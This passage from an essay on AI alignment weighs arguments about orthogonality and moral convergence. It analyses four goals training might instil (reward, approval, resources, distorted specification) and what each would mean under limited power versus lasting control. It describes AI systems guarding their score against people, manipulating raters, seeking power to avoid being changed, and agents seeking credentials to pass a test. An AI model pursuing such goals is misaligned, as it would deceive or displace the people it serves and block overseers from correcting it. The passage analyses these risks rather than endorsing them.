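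He also thinks that Bostrom's orthogonality thesis doesn't apply to such systems. No agent can work out the consequences of everything it might do, since even 24 yes-or-no considerations can combine in about 16.8 million ways. An intelligent agent therefore needs values to determine what is relevant. A system with a single arbitrary goal and no other values would get stuck considering possibilities long before it worked out that it needed to take over the world.

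Heylighen gives a good reason not to assume that an AI system will fear death because animals do. But his own theory suggests how a system without a body could acquire drives. Training keeps whatever scores well, as natural selection keeps whatever survives, and companies then keep the models that customers prefer. The agents that attacked Hugging Face weren't alive, but many of them sought credentials and infrastructure to help them pass a test. They didn't need to calculate every consequence first, just as people pursue money on the basis of rough guesses.

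Heylighen's argument also undermines Barnett's. Heylighen believes that feeling requires a vulnerable body, which language models lack. If he is right, nobody in a future that belonged only to such systems could enjoy it, and anyone who thinks that only conscious beings matter would have to consider it worthless.

Other optimists hope that any sufficiently capable mind would discover what is right and act on it, rewriting its own goal if that goal was wrong. Yudkowsky replies that a paperclip maximiser chooses whatever leads to the most paperclips, so it would judge a new goal by that standard too.

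The similar preferences of models from different companies are weak evidence that those preferences are right, because models trained on the same text would agree even if the text were wrong. Better evidence would be a model that developers had trained toward a bad goal and that rejected the goal after reasoning about it. In the experiments on insecure code and bad advice, the bad behaviour instead spread to other subjects.

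Even if capable minds agreed about morality, the result might not be good for people. Barnett notes that if AI systems could produce more welfare than we can, total utilitarianism might favour creating them even if this led to human extinction. If total utilitarianism were true, a system that discovered this and acted on it would be acting morally, even though the outcome would be disastrous for everyone alive.

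### Four candidate goals

The forecasts of which goals training would produce included reward, approval, resources and a distorted version of the written specification. The harm each goal would do depends on how powerful the system is and on whether we judge harm impartially or by the interests of people alive today.

| Goal | Present people, if the system has limited power | Present people, if it has lasting control | Impartial worth of a future it controls |
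|---|---|---|---|
| Reward | Careless work where nobody checks | It guards its score against them | Low, unless reward feels good |
| Approval | Flattery and worse decisions | It manipulates them or finds easier raters | Uncertain, perhaps shallow happiness |
| Resources | Overcharging and needless growth | It competes with them for what they need to live | Depends on how it uses the resources |
| Distorted specification | Mostly good service, with gaps | It leaves out something they need | Anything from good to terrible |

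A system that wanted reward would probably be easy to live with until it decided that people might one day lower its score. Storing a high number takes few resources, but the system might want a great deal of power to make sure that nobody could ever change it. If it succeeded, the future might resemble a mind replaying a single excellent experience forever, or it might contain no experience at all.

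A system that wanted approval would have a reason to keep people around to give it, but much less reason to keep them well informed or free. Heylighen retells an example of Yudkowsky's in which a system measures happiness by counting smiles, so it fills the universe with tiny smiling faces. An approval-seeking system might similarly replace eight billion people who sometimes complain with trillions of simple minds that never do. That would be terrible for people alive today. A total utilitarian might see some good in it if the simple minds were happy, but Yudkowsky would say that they only felt as though someone had helped them.

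Acquiring resources looks like the worst of these goals for people alive now. A system that always wanted more would want the land, energy and materials that people need. Rapid swamping is also easiest to imagine with this goal, because the system would value each additional star or power plant as much as the one before. It is less clear how bad this would be from an impartial perspective. Resources have no value until somebody uses them, so a solar system full of stockpiled resources would be worth nothing unless, as Barnett thinks possible, the minds managing the stockpiles enjoyed their work.

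The effects of a distorted specification depend on which principle is missing. If a system lost a rule about politeness but kept its concern for others, most people could live happily in the future it created, and it might treat them better than some human governments do. If it lost only its respect for people's own choices, it might look after them very well but never let them decide anything important, which is the life Sparrow warns against. If the system had limited power, a distorted specification would probably be the mildest of the four goals, because the system would mostly do what its developers wanted. If it had lasting control, this goal would carry the greatest risk of a near miss, because the system would be creating and caring for beings like us while following a slightly wrong idea of what is good for them.
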